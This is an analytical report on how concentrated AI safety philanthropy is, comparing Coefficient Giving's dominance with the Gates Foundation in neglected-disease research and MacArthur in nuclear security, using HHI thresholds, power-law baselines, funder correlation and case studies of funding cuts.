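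A similar rule for AI would exclude safety work that a company would do anyway to sell its products. It would leave out work to stop a chatbot from insulting customers, but would probably include research on whether a future model might hide its aims from its developers. Much of the work falls between these examples. Training a model to follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, so two careful analysts could reach very different totals from the same company accounts.

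One way to avoid the problem is to count only money that goes to outside recipients. The Gates Foundation supplied 24% of such funding for neglected-disease research in 2023. For AI safety, removing the British institute's $87 million budget from the table leaves $108 million in grants and pledges, of which Coefficient accounts for 61%. The break-even falls to $1.1 billion, but the identified money is only a tenth of that.

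Comparing only outside money is more useful for an independent research group, because the group can't apply to an AI company's internal safety budget if Coefficient rejects its proposal. On this basis, AI safety looks much more dependent on its largest funder than neglected-disease research does, unless the table misses around $1 billion a year in government grants for AI safety. Nobody can yet say which field's funding is more concentrated when companies' internal spending is included.

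### Payments and commitments

G-FINDER counts payments, while the Coefficient figures are commitments, so a large award paid over several years can inflate Coefficient's total for a single year.

Coefficient's 2025 award of $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact covers three years. Spreading it evenly over those years would put $8.5 million in 2025 and lower Coefficient's share for that year from 72.2% to 71.4%, so an award of this size has little effect by itself.

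The $160 million award to the research group Resolution matters more. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says that $108 million is a base grant and the other $52 million depends on how well the group hires and how much computing power it needs. Coefficient confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation, but Resolution is still building its team and will probably need years to spend the money.

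Coefficient's expected 2026 share of 54.0% counts the whole award in that year. If Coefficient paid the award in equal parts over four years, its 2026 share would be 50.8%. A database of commitments would include the extra $52 million even if Resolution never met the conditions for receiving it. The base grant also includes a small budget for Resolution to give to others, which could be counted again as Resolution's own giving.

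Two more awards from 2026 have the same effect. Coefficient Giving has recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which collects data on AI's progress. Spreading these two awards and the Resolution grant over the years they cover would lower Coefficient's expected share for 2026 to 48%.

Coefficient committed a total of $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. If it paid half of each year's commitments immediately and half the next year, it paid out about $260 million in 2025. Counting payments instead of commitments would lower its share of giving from 69% to 62% in 2025 and, by the same rough method, from 54% to 44% in 2026.

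This correction probably goes too far, because it leaves the other grantmakers' totals unchanged. Some of those totals will also include multi-year grants, and spreading them over several years would raise Coefficient's share again. Even so, AI safety looks somewhat more concentrated than it would in a survey that followed G-FINDER's rules, because a funder growing this fast commits more each year than it pays out.

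### Research, policy and training

G-FINDER counts research on new products and leaves out delivery, advocacy and general capacity building. AI safety totals include the equivalents of all three, such as policy campaigns and courses for people who want to enter the field. Comparing only research money would be fairest, but the published figures don't separate it out. Manifund gives one total per grantmaker, and Coefficient's $351 million combines research with fieldbuilding.

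Even single grants can combine research and field-building. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* (2026) records a $28.7 million grant from Coefficient to FAR.AI, a research non-profit, in September 2025. As the title suggests, the money was for both. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), the group's own announcement, says that its new funding will expand both but doesn't divide the total between them. To separate the two, someone would have to ask FAR.AI and hundreds of other grantees how they spent their money.

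Coefficient's share of research funding depends on whether it spends a larger or smaller proportion of its money on research than the other grantmakers do. If they all spend the same proportion, Coefficient's share is 72%, whatever that proportion is. If the others spend twice as large a proportion as Coefficient, its share falls to 57%. If Coefficient spends twice as large a proportion as the others, its share rises to 84%, about the same as the Gates Foundation's.

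It's unclear whether counting only research funding would raise or lower Coefficient's share. Schmidt Sciences' AI safety money goes to research, and Coefficient has admitted that it was slow to fund technical work before 2025, so the restriction might have lowered Coefficient's share a few years ago. But Coefficient's biggest new awards in 2026 are mostly for research, including those to Resolution and Redwood, so the restriction could raise its share now.

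In nuclear security, MacArthur paid mainly for policy research, training and unofficial diplomacy, almost none of which would count under G-FINDER's rules. A fair comparison would use only AI safety's policy and training grants, but the same gap in the data prevents that too. The 72% figure falls between those of two fields that each resemble a different part of AI safety.

### One year or several

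A single year can be misleading even when a survey counts payments. Japan's government supports the GHIT Fund, which pays for global health research, in a two-year cycle. Impact Global Health reports that Japan paid $21 million in 2021, just over $5 million in 2022 and $24 million in 2023. The 2022 payment was about a third of the average for 2022 and 2023.

The Gates Foundation's share is steadier because each grant is much smaller than the field's total funding. The foundation provided 82% of philanthropic funding in 2022 and 2023 combined, and 83% in 2023 alone.

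AI safety has changed much faster. Between 2024 and 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's giving will have risen by a little over half, and Coefficient's commitments about sixfold. Coefficient's share might have risen sharply if other large funders hadn't arrived or expanded in the same period.

The dates of the accounting year matter too. Coefficient committed $352 million in August 2026, and an organisation whose financial year ended in July would report all of that in its next financial year. G-FINDER accepts each participant's own financial year, so the same thing could happen in a similar survey of AI safety.

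By Coefficient's own figures, its share of funding for technical safety, security and fieldbuilding was about 69% in both 2024 and 2025, and may be 54% in 2026. The average of the three shares is 64%. Dividing Coefficient's three-year total by the total for all funders gives 58%, because 2026 accounts for 71% of the money. The 58% average is less reliable, even though it gives every dollar equal weight, because most of the 2026 numbers are plans and estimates.

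Both methods give 69% for 2024 and 2025 together, which is the best multi-year figure for now. It is close enough to 72% that the choice of year barely affects the comparison with Gates or MacArthur. The 2026 figure could change that once grantmakers report what they gave.

### The fields compared

The table gives philanthropic shares uncorrected for timing or scope because the data are too thin to correct them. The all-sector column shows the same funder's share of money from all sources, even where a government agency gives more. That column is blank for AI safety because companies' internal spending could change the share completely, and for nuclear security because most government spending there pays for the weapons themselves.

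| Field | Year | Funder | Philanthropic share | All-sector share | Quality of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 72% | | Fair: public grant lists and some estimates |
| AI safety, by donor | 2025 | Good Ventures | about 58% | | Weak: assumes AI safety has the same mix of donors as Coefficient's other causes |
| AI safety, expected | 2026 | Coefficient Giving | 54% | | Weak: mostly plans and forecasts |
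| Neglected-disease research | 2023 | Gates Foundation | 83% | 19% | Good: annual survey that compares funders' and recipients' reports |
| Malaria research | 2024 | Gates Foundation | | 24% | Fair: news infographic with no source named |
| Nuclear security | 2014–2020 | MacArthur Foundation | 32% | | Fair: funders' association data, averaged over seven years |
| Nuclear security | Not stated | MacArthur Foundation | about 45% | | Weak: the foundation's own estimate |
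| Criminal justice reform, US | 2014–2018 | MacArthur Foundation | 25% | | Fair: grant records, averaged over five years |

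## Deciding what counts as unusually concentrated

Whether Coefficient Giving's 72% share of AI safety philanthropy is unusual depends on the standard used. An analyst could rank AI safety against other fields by donor concentration, apply the limits that competition authorities use, or estimate how large the top funder's share would be from ordinary wealth inequality alone. All three treat every funder as separate, so a fourth standard is needed to account for whether the funders' money and judgement are independent.

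### Rank among similar fields

AI safety ranks second of the four fields with a comparable figure, behind neglected-disease research (83%) and ahead of nuclear security (32%) and criminal justice reform (25%). Four fields are too few for a rank to mean much, since a field picked at random would come first or second half the time and first a quarter of the time. To show that AI safety is among the most concentrated 5% of fields, an analyst would need at least 19 others to compare it with. They would also have to choose those fields without knowing their shares, to avoid picking only concentrated ones.

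Of the fields compared, only neglected-disease research is similar in size to AI safety. Nuclear security and criminal justice reform are much smaller, and climate work is much larger. AI safety is less concentrated than neglected-disease research. It may be concentrated partly because it is young, since neglected-disease research also relied more on one funder when it was younger. The Gates Foundation's share was nearly 90% in 2008.

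AI safety looks far more unusual when compared with broad areas of philanthropy. According to *How a few foundations shape academic culture*, by the American think tank AEI, 25 foundations provide nearly 80% of disclosed private funding for the humanities, arts and social sciences. AEI thinks this gives them "standard-setting power" over which questions and methods can get money. In AI safety, two grantmakers, Coefficient and Longview, supplied 83% in 2025. For science as a whole, *Mapping Philanthropic Support of Science* (2022) found that the 200 largest funders, or 0.3% of all grantmaking organisations, gave 66% of the money, which is a smaller share than Coefficient alone has in AI safety.

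These comparisons exaggerate the difference, because adding fields together hides the concentration inside them. Suppose that ten fields of equal size each get 72% of their money from a different foundation, which funds nothing else. The largest foundation's share of the combined total is only 7.2%, even though each field is as concentrated as AI safety. According to Granted, a company that serves grant applicants, the Lilly Endowment, the richest foundation in the United States, holds 6.9% of all American foundation assets. The largest funder's share of any one field those foundations support could still be almost anything.

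Some evidence suggests that many causes have few large funders. Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient was then called, examined 82 large foundations and found that only eight or nine of them worked on each of several fairly common international causes, such as health in developing countries and foreign policy analysis. But a count of foundations doesn't show how much each one gave. Ranking fields by concentration properly would require the largest funder's share in each field, which none of these studies provides.

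Even in a good ranking, AI safety's position could change because of events in other fields. If the Gates Foundation stopped funding neglected-disease research, AI safety might become the most concentrated of the four fields without any change in its own funding. A field can also rank low and still be vulnerable to losing a major donor. Nuclear security ranked third of the four and still lost about a third of its philanthropic money when MacArthur left.

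### Thresholds from competition law

Competition authorities use fixed limits, so they don't need to choose a comparison group. Under the Department of Justice's *Guideline 1*, a market with an HHI above 1,800 is "highly concentrated". American authorities presume that a merger is illegal if it raises the HHI by more than 100 points and either leaves the market above 1,800 or gives the merged firm a market share over 30%. The companies can try to rebut this presumption with evidence. The rules date from 2023. After a change of administration, Ferguson (2025), in *Merger Guidelines*, told the staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which he chaired, to keep using them.

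The limits come from legal history as much as from economics. The authorities adopted the 1,800 figure in 1982, raised it in 2010 and returned to it in 2023, when they decided that it better reflected the law and the risks to competition. The 30% limit comes from a 1963 Supreme Court ruling on a bank merger. The court was sure that a 30% share was dangerous, but it did not try to name the smallest share that would be.

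AI safety is well over both limits. Its HHI was 5,408 in 2025, three times the threshold, and would still be 3,297 in 2026 if every grantmaker met its forecast. But most of the other fields are over a limit too. Neglected-disease philanthropy has an HHI of about 7,100, or about 2,300 with government and company money included. MacArthur's 32% share of nuclear security funding was over the share limit. Only criminal justice reform might be under both limits, and only if the funders ranked below MacArthur were small enough.

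A small field will almost inevitably have an HHI above 1,800. The Justice Department gives the examples of a market with five equal firms, which has an HHI of 2,000, and one with six equal firms, which has an HHI of 1,667. Any field with five or fewer funders is therefore above 1,800, however evenly they give. So is any field in which one funder gives more than 42.5% of the money, since 42.5 squared is 1,806.

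Funders rarely give equal amounts, so a field needs many of them to get below the threshold. Suppose the second-largest funder gives half as much as the largest, the third-largest gives a third as much as the largest, and so on. Ten funders then produce an HHI of 1,807, and the field needs an eleventh to get below the threshold. If only eight or nine large foundations work on a fairly common international cause, many less popular causes will be above it.

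The limits also apply to mergers, and no law forbids a market from having an HHI of 5,408. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two firms' shares. Coefficient had 72.2% of the field in 2025, so absorbing any grantmaker with over 0.7% would have added more than 100 points. Of the seven others in that year's table, only the Long-Term Future Fund, with 0.2%, was small enough to keep the increase below 100.

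Counting Moskovitz's 2026 gifts through the Survival and Flourishing Fund with Coefficient's money raises that year's expected HHI by about 160 points. Antitrust authorities would presume that a merger between two companies with that effect was illegal. Unlike a merger, though, Moskovitz's arrival removed no funder from the field, and the fund's round paid out more than twice the highest amount forecast.

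The example illustrates the main difference between donors and sellers. When two sellers merge, their customers lose an alternative and may have to pay more. Grantees want donors to give more, and when the largest donor does so, the index rises. If Coefficient had given twice as much in 2025 and everyone else had given the same, the HHI would have risen to about 7,100, though no grantee would have received less. Halving Coefficient's giving instead would have lowered the HHI to about 3,660, but the field would have received $204.5 million less.

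Cooperation between rivals is another practice that competition law treats as a danger but that may be useful in philanthropy. Carnegie and the other members of its nuclear consortium invite and judge proposals together. Sellers who made decisions jointly in this way would look like a cartel, but joint review can let an applicant write one proposal instead of five.

A funder with few rivals is more like a dominant buyer than a dominant seller, because it can influence what researchers work on and on what terms. An HHI limit might help detect that power. But someone would first have to find out how concentrated a field can become before grantees suffer, because antitrust authorities did not choose the 1,800 threshold with grantees in mind.

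One measure in the guidelines does transfer fairly well. Where there is a wide gap between the main firms and their smaller rivals, the authorities may count the significant competitors. An AI safety organisation that needs $10 million a year might count the grantmakers that give the field at least $50 million. By Manifund's figures, there were two in 2025 and there will be six in 2026 if the grantmakers' plans hold. Unlike the HHI, this count doesn't get worse when Coefficient gives more.

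### A statistical baseline

Fortunes are very unequal, so we should expect the largest donor to any field to give much more than any other donor. A baseline is an estimate of how much more. In the simplest version, giving falls as 1/rank, so the second-largest donor gives half as much as the largest, and the tenth gives a tenth as much. The largest donor's share is then 1 divided by the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, with one term for each donor. If giving falls as 1/rank² instead, the second donor gives a quarter as much as the first, and the third gives a ninth as much.

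| Number of donors | Top share if giving falls as 1/rank | Top share if giving falls as 1/rank squared |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 34% | 65% |
| 100 | 19% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 13% | 61% |

In the middle column, the largest donor's share keeps falling as donors join, because total giving grows without limit. In the last column, it settles at about 61%, because donors far down the list give almost nothing. Coefficient's 72% is more than twice the 34% predicted for ten donors in the middle column, but not much above the 65% predicted in the last. Whether 72% is unusually concentrated therefore depends almost entirely on which column's rule is closer to real giving.

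The 1/rank rule closely fits the distribution of assets among American foundations. Granted counts 121,207 foundations, of which the top 10 hold 23% of the assets and the top 100 hold 43%. The rule predicts 24% and 42%. It also predicts 8% for the largest foundation, the Lilly Endowment, which holds 6.9%.

The 1/rank rule fits what people give away less closely. On the Philanthropy 50, a list of the largest American donors, Granted reports that Michael Bloomberg gave 19% of the total and the top four gave 55%, while the rule predicts 22% and 46%. In science, the 200 largest funders give 66% of the money, while the rule predicts about half. Giving can be somewhat more concentrated than 1/rank predicts, but it is far less concentrated in these cases than 1/rank squared would predict, which would give the top donor on a list of fifty about 62%.

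For the eight grantmakers in the 2025 table of AI safety funders, a 1/rank rule predicts a top share of 37%, about half of Coefficient's actual share. The other seven fit the rule much better. Starting from Longview's $60 million, the rule predicts that the next six gave about 30, 20, 15, 12, 10 and 9 million dollars. They actually gave 35, 30, 15, 10, 6 and 1.2 million.

Coefficient is the exception. Based on what Longview gave as the second-largest funder, the largest would be expected to give $120 million, but Coefficient gave 3.4 times that. Neglected-disease research has a similar gap. Wellcome, the second-largest funder, gave $109 million, so the largest would be expected to give about $218 million, but the Gates Foundation gave 3.6 times that.

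Economists often describe large fortunes with a Pareto distribution, which can be used to estimate how often such a gap would arise by luck. In this distribution, the proportion of fortunes above a size *x* falls as 1/*x*^α. The 1/rank rule corresponds to α = 1, and a higher α means that fortunes are more equal. If a field's donors are a random draw from the rich and each gives the same fraction of their wealth, the probability that the largest donor gives at least *r* times as much as the second-largest is 1/*r*^α, however many donors there are.

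Coefficient gave 6.8 times as much as Longview. The probability of a ratio at least that large is 15% with α = 1 and 6% with α = 1.5. The Gates Foundation gave 7.1 times as much as Wellcome, and the corresponding probabilities are 14% and 5%. By this standard AI safety is unusually concentrated, but someone who looked at twenty fields would expect to find at least one like it.

This is only an illustration, and it ranks grantmakers rather than the donors behind them. On the rougher figures for donors, Good Ventures gave about nine times as much as Jaan Tallinn. If α is 1, a gap at least that large has a probability of 11%. The true gap is smaller if another donor who gives through Longview or Coefficient gave more than Tallinn.

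Donors don't choose causes at random. In *Collective Philanthropy* (2013), Gottesman, Reagan and Dodds studied gifts to individual institutions in education, medicine, art, public support and religion. The gifts roughly followed a power law (the family of patterns that includes 1/rank). Its form differed between categories but was fairly constant within each. A rule fitted to all American foundations may therefore be wrong for AI safety. Fitting it to similar fields would be better, but the analyst would have to decide which fields are similar.

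The baseline can also change. According to Granted, the top donor on the Philanthropy 50 a decade ago typically supplied 8% to 12% of the total, about half of Bloomberg's share. If the largest donors' share of giving is growing in every field, a share that once looked extreme will come to look normal, but a field that depends on one of these donors will be just as vulnerable to losing that donor.

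### Independence

Having more donors spreads risk only if their wealth and judgement aren't correlated. If ten donors all hold shares in one company, the risk is much closer to that of relying on a single donor than the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI) indicates.

The effective number of independent funders depends on how closely their giving moves together. Suppose each funder's giving is equally volatile in percentage terms and every pair of funders has the same correlation, ρ, which is 0 if their giving is unrelated and 1 if it always rises and falls together. If *H* is the HHI divided by 10,000, the effective number of independent funders is 1/(*H* + ρ(1 − *H*)). This equals the ordinary effective number, 1/*H*, when ρ is 0, but it cannot exceed two when ρ is 0.5, however many donors there are.

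Based on the grantmakers' forecasts, AI safety's effective number of funders rises from 1.85 in 2025 to 3.0 in 2026. If the funders were unrelated in 2025, a correlation of about 0.3 between them in 2026 would cancel that increase. Nobody can measure the correlation yet, because most of these funders have only a few years of records. But it is unlikely to be zero, because much of the money now coming into philanthropy originated in two AI companies.

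Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reports that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, worth $112 billion at the offering price. The company matches gifts of shares by its 5,300 employees and plans to put 5% of its own shares into a public benefit fund.

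The OpenAI Foundation is richer still. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports that it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares at the end of 2025. That made it the largest American charity by assets, ahead of the Gates Foundation, according to IT之家's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese report on the foundation's tax filing. Just over 1% of the $167 billion would cover what the thirteen grantmakers expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

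Nobody knows how much of this money will go to AI safety, but a rough scenario shows how it could change the measures. Suppose that Anthropic's founders give away the $112 billion evenly over 20 years, or $5.6 billion a year, and that AI safety gets either a tenth or a quarter of it. The table adds AI safety's yearly share to the 2026 forecasts and leaves everything else unchanged.

| | 2026 forecasts | With a tenth of the founders' giving | With a quarter |
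|---|---|---|---|
| Added giving per year | | $560m | $1,400m |
| Coefficient's share | 54% | 41% | 31% |
| Effective number of funders, counting each founder separately | 3.0 | 4.9 | 7.5 |
| Effective number, counting the founders and the OpenAI Foundation as one funder | 3.0 | 3.4 | 2.8 |
| Share of money from Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI Foundation | 13% | 34% | 51% |

If a quarter of the founders' giving goes to AI safety, the field appears to have more than twice as many effective funders as it does now. But half of its money would then depend on the value of two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, and counting that half as one source makes the field slightly more concentrated than it is now. Treating them as one source is an extreme assumption, because the two compete and one may gain at the other's expense, but a general fall in the value of AI companies would hurt both.

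There are signs that such a fall could happen. Pollard mentions turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia and high borrowing costs. EconoTimes reported in December that OpenAI's annualised revenue had been stuck at about $50 billion for two months, and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. Many Anthropic employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so the share price could change a lot before grantees receive any money.

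A fall in the share price need not cause an equal fall in grants. According to IT之家, the OpenAI Foundation has approved $1 billion in grants over eight months and has already paid out several hundred million. The $1 billion is 0.6% of the foundation's assets at the end of 2025. Even after losing 90% of their value, those assets would be worth nearly $17 billion, enough for many years of grants. Anthropic's founders can also reduce the risk by selling shares early and putting the proceeds into a diversified fund. AI safety would be most exposed if donors kept their shares and promised grants based on the current price, as FTX's charity did before the fortune behind it disappeared.

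Critics worry that concentrated funding could affect groups' judgement as well as their finances. Some AI safety groups test Anthropic's models or campaign for laws that would restrict the company. If its founders and staff became their main donors, these groups would depend on people whose gifts are worth less when the company does badly. The donors could influence the field without threatening anyone, because people who believe in their company's approach to safety will tend to prefer groups that share it. Groups that want the company to stop or slow down may attract few of these donors.

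Others object to the donors' general outlook. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, complains that the IPO has enriched many followers of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reason to find the most effective ways to help others. Coefficient also has close links to the movement, so a field could gain hundreds of new donors who reach much the same conclusions as its old donor.

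Some funders have taken steps to protect their independence. In October 2026, according to Manifund, Coefficient said that it and Good Ventures would by default keep no stake in the AI and biosecurity companies they invest in. They give the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation instead, so that they have no financial interest in the companies affected by the AI policy work they fund. The Astralis Foundation goes further and takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. No single donor dominates Astralis, but it expects to supply only about 5% of the field's money in 2026.

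The Anthropic donors' interest in charity seems to predate their wealth. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, recalled that he and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive, spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which causes could do the most good. This makes the pledges less likely to be public relations, but people can be sincere about charity and still find it hard to fund their own company's critics. The size of Anthropic's staff is probably a better safeguard, because some of its 5,300 employees will disagree with its management or with one another.

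The new donors' judgement will add less variety if they all use the same grantmaker. Pollard describes Coefficient as well placed to handle the extra donations. If the scenario's $560 million a year from the founders went through Coefficient, its share of grantmaking would be 65% instead of 41%, even though the money came from more people. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, said in July 2026 that Coefficient might grow a lot but that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role". He said there was a great deal of room for other organisations and approaches.

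Coefficient's main donors, Moskovitz and Tuna, also have ties to Anthropic. Moskovitz was an early investor, and a spokesperson told *The New York Times* that the couple had moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 so that they would not personally profit from it. The transfer addresses the objection that they could get richer from decisions their grantees influence, but the non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic's shares rise. The couple have not disclosed which non-profit it is, so outsiders can't tell how much AI safety funding already depends on Anthropic's success.

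## What a dominant funder's choices do to a field

If a field's largest funder provides a share *s* of the total funding and then leaves, the other funders have to multiply their giving by 1/(1 − *s*) to restore the total. In 2025 Coefficient Giving gave $409 million to AI safety and the other grantmakers gave $157 million, so to replace Coefficient, the others would have had to give 3.6 times as much.

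The table applies this test to several fields. The last column assumes the funder gives three years' notice and keeps paying until it leaves, so other funders can grow gradually.

| Money counted | Largest foundation or grantmaker | Share | Others must multiply their giving by | Growth needed per year with three years' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neglected-disease philanthropy, 2023 | Gates Foundation | 83% | 6.0 | 82% |
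| AI safety philanthropy, 2025 | Coefficient Giving | 72% | 3.6 | 53% |
| All funding for product development partnerships (PDPs), 2023 | Gates Foundation | about 48% | 1.9 | 24% |
| Nuclear security philanthropy, foundation's own estimate | MacArthur Foundation | about 45% | 1.8 | 22% |
| Nuclear security philanthropy, 2014–2020 | MacArthur Foundation | 32% | 1.5 | 14% |
| All neglected-disease research funding, 2023 | Gates Foundation | 19% | 1.2 | 7% |

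The multiplier rises faster as the share grows. Increasing the share from 32% to 45% raises the multiplier from 1.5 to 1.8, but increasing it from 72% to 83% raises the multiplier from 3.6 to 6.0. Errors in estimating the share therefore change the multiplier more when the share is high. Coefficient's share could plausibly be anywhere from 60% to 75%, which gives multipliers from 2.5 to 4.0.

Other funders may not replace a donor who leaves, even when the multiplier is low. MacArthur gave its nuclear grantees about three years' notice, and the other funders still fell far short of the 14–22% annual growth needed to replace its funding. Those funders could also have cut their giving at the same time, as AI safety donors with shares in the same companies might. Even if total funding recovers, the new money may not go to the same work. For example, most of the government money that makes Gates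 look replaceable doesn't go to product development partnerships.

Other omissions make the test too pessimistic. Grantees may have reserves, and Coefficient's multi-year awards would keep funding some of them after it stopped making new awards. New funders may also enter the field. If the forecasts for 2026 are right, grantmakers other than Coefficient will give $852 million to AI safety, which is 50% more than the field had in 2025 with Coefficient's money included. Organisations that had expanded because they expected Coefficient's $1 billion would still be in serious trouble.

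Dominant funders cut their budgets more often than they leave a field. If the largest funder, with a share *s* of total giving, cuts its giving by a fraction *k*, the others have to increase theirs by *ks*/(1 − *s*) to make up the difference. If Coefficient had cut its giving by 10% in 2025, everyone else would have had to give 26% more. For a 10% cut by Gates, other philanthropists in neglected-disease research would have had to give 50% more.

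### Cuts to product development partnerships

The Gates Foundation and several governments have cut their funding for product development partnerships (PDPs). According to Impact Global Health's *G-FINDER 2024* (2025), PDPs' neglected-disease funding fell for five years in a row to a record low in 2023, less than half its 2014 level and over 60% below its 2008 peak.

Gates accounts for a large part of the long decline. Its PDP grants in 2023 were almost three-quarters below their 2008 peak and more than $100 million below their 2018 level. The UK cut its PDP funding by almost two-thirds between 2020 and 2021, to about the $40 million it gave in 2023, which implies a loss of roughly $75 million a year. Germany's research ministry cut its funding from $22 million in 2018 to $4 million in 2023. Gates therefore made about half of the three funders' combined cuts, or somewhat more.

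In 2023 Gates gave PDPs $12 million more than the year before, while all the other funders together gave about $28 million less. NIH made the largest cut, $17 million. Most PDPs didn't benefit from Gates's increase. IAVI, which works on vaccines against HIV and other diseases, received an extra $24 million from the foundation, and the Medicines for Malaria Venture received an extra $6 million. Together, the remaining PDPs must have received about $18 million less from Gates than the year before.

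The next year Gates cut its PDP grants by nearly a quarter, or about $35 million. Other funders would have had to give about 22% more to make up for it. Within a year, the UK replaced about three-fifths of the money by increasing its own funding by 55%, or $22 million. That increase may not last, because the UK is reducing its aid budget to 0.3% of national income by 2027. Anderson also reports that Veronika von Messling, a senior official in Germany's research ministry, praised PDPs as "an amazingly good deal" in October 2026 but then warned them that good work no longer guaranteed funding.

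### DNDi's accounts and its limit on donors

Spending on research and access to treatments by the Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), the product development partnership behind the new sleeping sickness tablets, fell 23%, from €48.8 million in 2024 to €37.8 million in 2025, according to DNDi's *2025 Financial Report* (2026). The accounts don't support attributing the fall to the Gates cuts.

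DNDi's income from governments and other public bodies fell by €9.5 million in 2025, while its income from foundations, companies and individuals rose by €1.0 million. Gates contributed €3.8 million, about 7% of DNDi's spending. Wellcome contributed more, and the UK government contributed €9.4 million.

The governments may not have caused all of the fall either. DNDi records income from a multi-year grant when it reaches the agreed milestones, so its recorded income drops when projects finish or slow down. More than half of the reduction in research and access spending came from work to get finished treatments to patients, and some of that work may have ended. DNDi also restructured in 2024, which lowered its staff costs in 2025.

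Other parts of the accounts show financial pressure more clearly. DNDi used €4.4 million of its reserves in 2025 and lists "donor exit" among its key risks. Gates also cut a grant for work on river blindness and related worm infections from $8.2 million to $2 million. The cut was larger than Gates's total contribution to DNDi in 2025, and some of the loss will fall in later years.

The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi) says that no single donor may contribute more than 25% of its overall budget, so that it stays free to work where the needs are greatest. Most AI safety groups would find this rule hard to follow. DNDi has had some version of it for about a decade and complied in 2025, when its largest donor, the UK, covered 18% of its spending. If the UK left, the other donors would have to give about 1.2 times as much to make up the difference. The Gates Foundation supplied nearly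 half of all funding for product development partnerships like DNDi in 2023, so an organisation can be much less dependent on a funder than its field is.

The limit applies to the organisation as a whole, and funding for individual projects is far more concentrated. Gates paid for about half of DNDi's 2025 spending on acoziborole, the sleeping sickness drug. Wellcome paid for 63% of the work on a group of early drug candidates for leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, and NIH paid for nearly all of one antiviral project. A donor that supplies 7% of the budget can therefore decide whether a particular drug goes ahead. The limit also does little to protect DNDi if many governments cut their aid budgets together, since public bodies provided 64% of its income in 2025.

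DNDi's other protection is its capital, which was €37.0 million at the end of 2025, enough for about eight months of spending. It also received €28.3 million that year from a priority review voucher, a saleable right to a faster drug review that the American regulator awards for some neglected-disease treatments. That payment was more than seven times Gates's contribution for the year. Few AI safety organisations could expect a similar payment, because their work rarely leads to a product that earns a government reward.

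### Influence on research priorities

The best-known complaint about how a funder's choices affect a field came from Arata Kochi, the head of the World Health Organization's malaria programme, in a memo to the agency's director-general that The New York Times reported on in February 2008. Kochi wrote that the Gates Foundation's dominance of malaria research could stifle the diversity of scientists' views. He called leading researchers a "cartel" whose linked funding gave each of them a reason to protect the others' work and made independent reviewers hard to find. He also objected to pressure on WHO to recommend a preventive treatment for infants on evidence he thought was too weak.

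Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, disagreed, saying the foundation encouraged a lot of outside review. WHO recommended the treatment for parts of Africa in 2010, so the foundation and the scientists it funded may have been right about the medicine. But Kochi's point about reviewers could still be correct, because a field can reach the right answer without independent reviewers. His memo is the account of one well-placed official who had his own agency's authority to defend, and it doesn't show how often the problem arose. In 2025, Impact Global Health raised a milder version of the concern, writing that funders can introduce biases by repeatedly consulting the same experts.

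BMJ Group's *World Health Organization's priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* describes a study in BMJ Global Health of the Gates Foundation's grants to WHO, which totalled $5.5 billion between 2000 and 2024. More than half went to polio and vaccine projects, and relatively little went to other WHO priorities, such as non-communicable diseases and strengthening health systems. This is good evidence that the grants followed the foundation's own priorities, but weaker evidence that they changed WHO's, because WHO might have had no extra money for health systems without them. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would have to find out whether WHO moved its own flexible money or staff towards the subjects the foundation favoured.

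The evidence of influence is more direct in tuberculosis research. Global spending on tuberculosis vaccines nearly doubled in two years, and most of the new money went to the Gates Medical Research Institute for late-stage trials of the M72 vaccine. Tuberculosis's share of neglected-disease vaccine funding rose from 5% in 2018 to 12% in 2023. Gates and Wellcome, M72's philanthropic backers, reduced their spending on other neglected diseases in 2022 and 2023, so Impact Global Health concludes that the money for M72 came from funding for other diseases. Funding for HIV and malaria vaccines also fell for other reasons, including failed HIV trials and the approval of two malaria vaccines.

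Whether the shift was a mistake depends largely on the trial's results. Impact Global Health estimates the new tuberculosis vaccine's efficacy at around 50%, compared with roughly 45% for the existing one, with about a 30% chance that the new one is worse. Even a five-point improvement could prevent up to two million deaths over 25 years in India alone. A funder could reasonably take or reject this bet, but very few people made the decision, and it also affected diseases unrelated to tuberculosis.

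Campaigners who want more tuberculosis research have mixed feelings about their largest funders. The Treatment Action Group (TAG), which tracks this spending, recorded $1.2 billion in 2023, the most it had ever found. The NIH and the Gates Foundation supplied 53% of it, and TAG called relying on a few "megafunders" a threat to the field.

The Gates Foundation's tuberculosis programme spent $283 million in 2024 and $215 million in 2025, according to the foundation's *Annual Report 2024* and *Annual Report 2025*. The $68 million drop is equal to 44% of what all other philanthropists gave to research on every neglected disease in 2023. It may not reflect a change in priorities, because some of the programme's money pays for things other than research and trial costs naturally rise and fall. Still, most other foundations could not cover a drop of that size.

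### Coefficient's blind spots in AI safety

Because Coefficient Giving provides about 70% of the field's philanthropic money, its slow start in funding technical safety research could delay most of the field's growth. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had acted earlier, but it gave only about $15 million in 2025. Coefficient's commitments rose sharply that year, which is consistent with its account that it was catching up, although better opportunities and faster AI progress would also have led it to give more.

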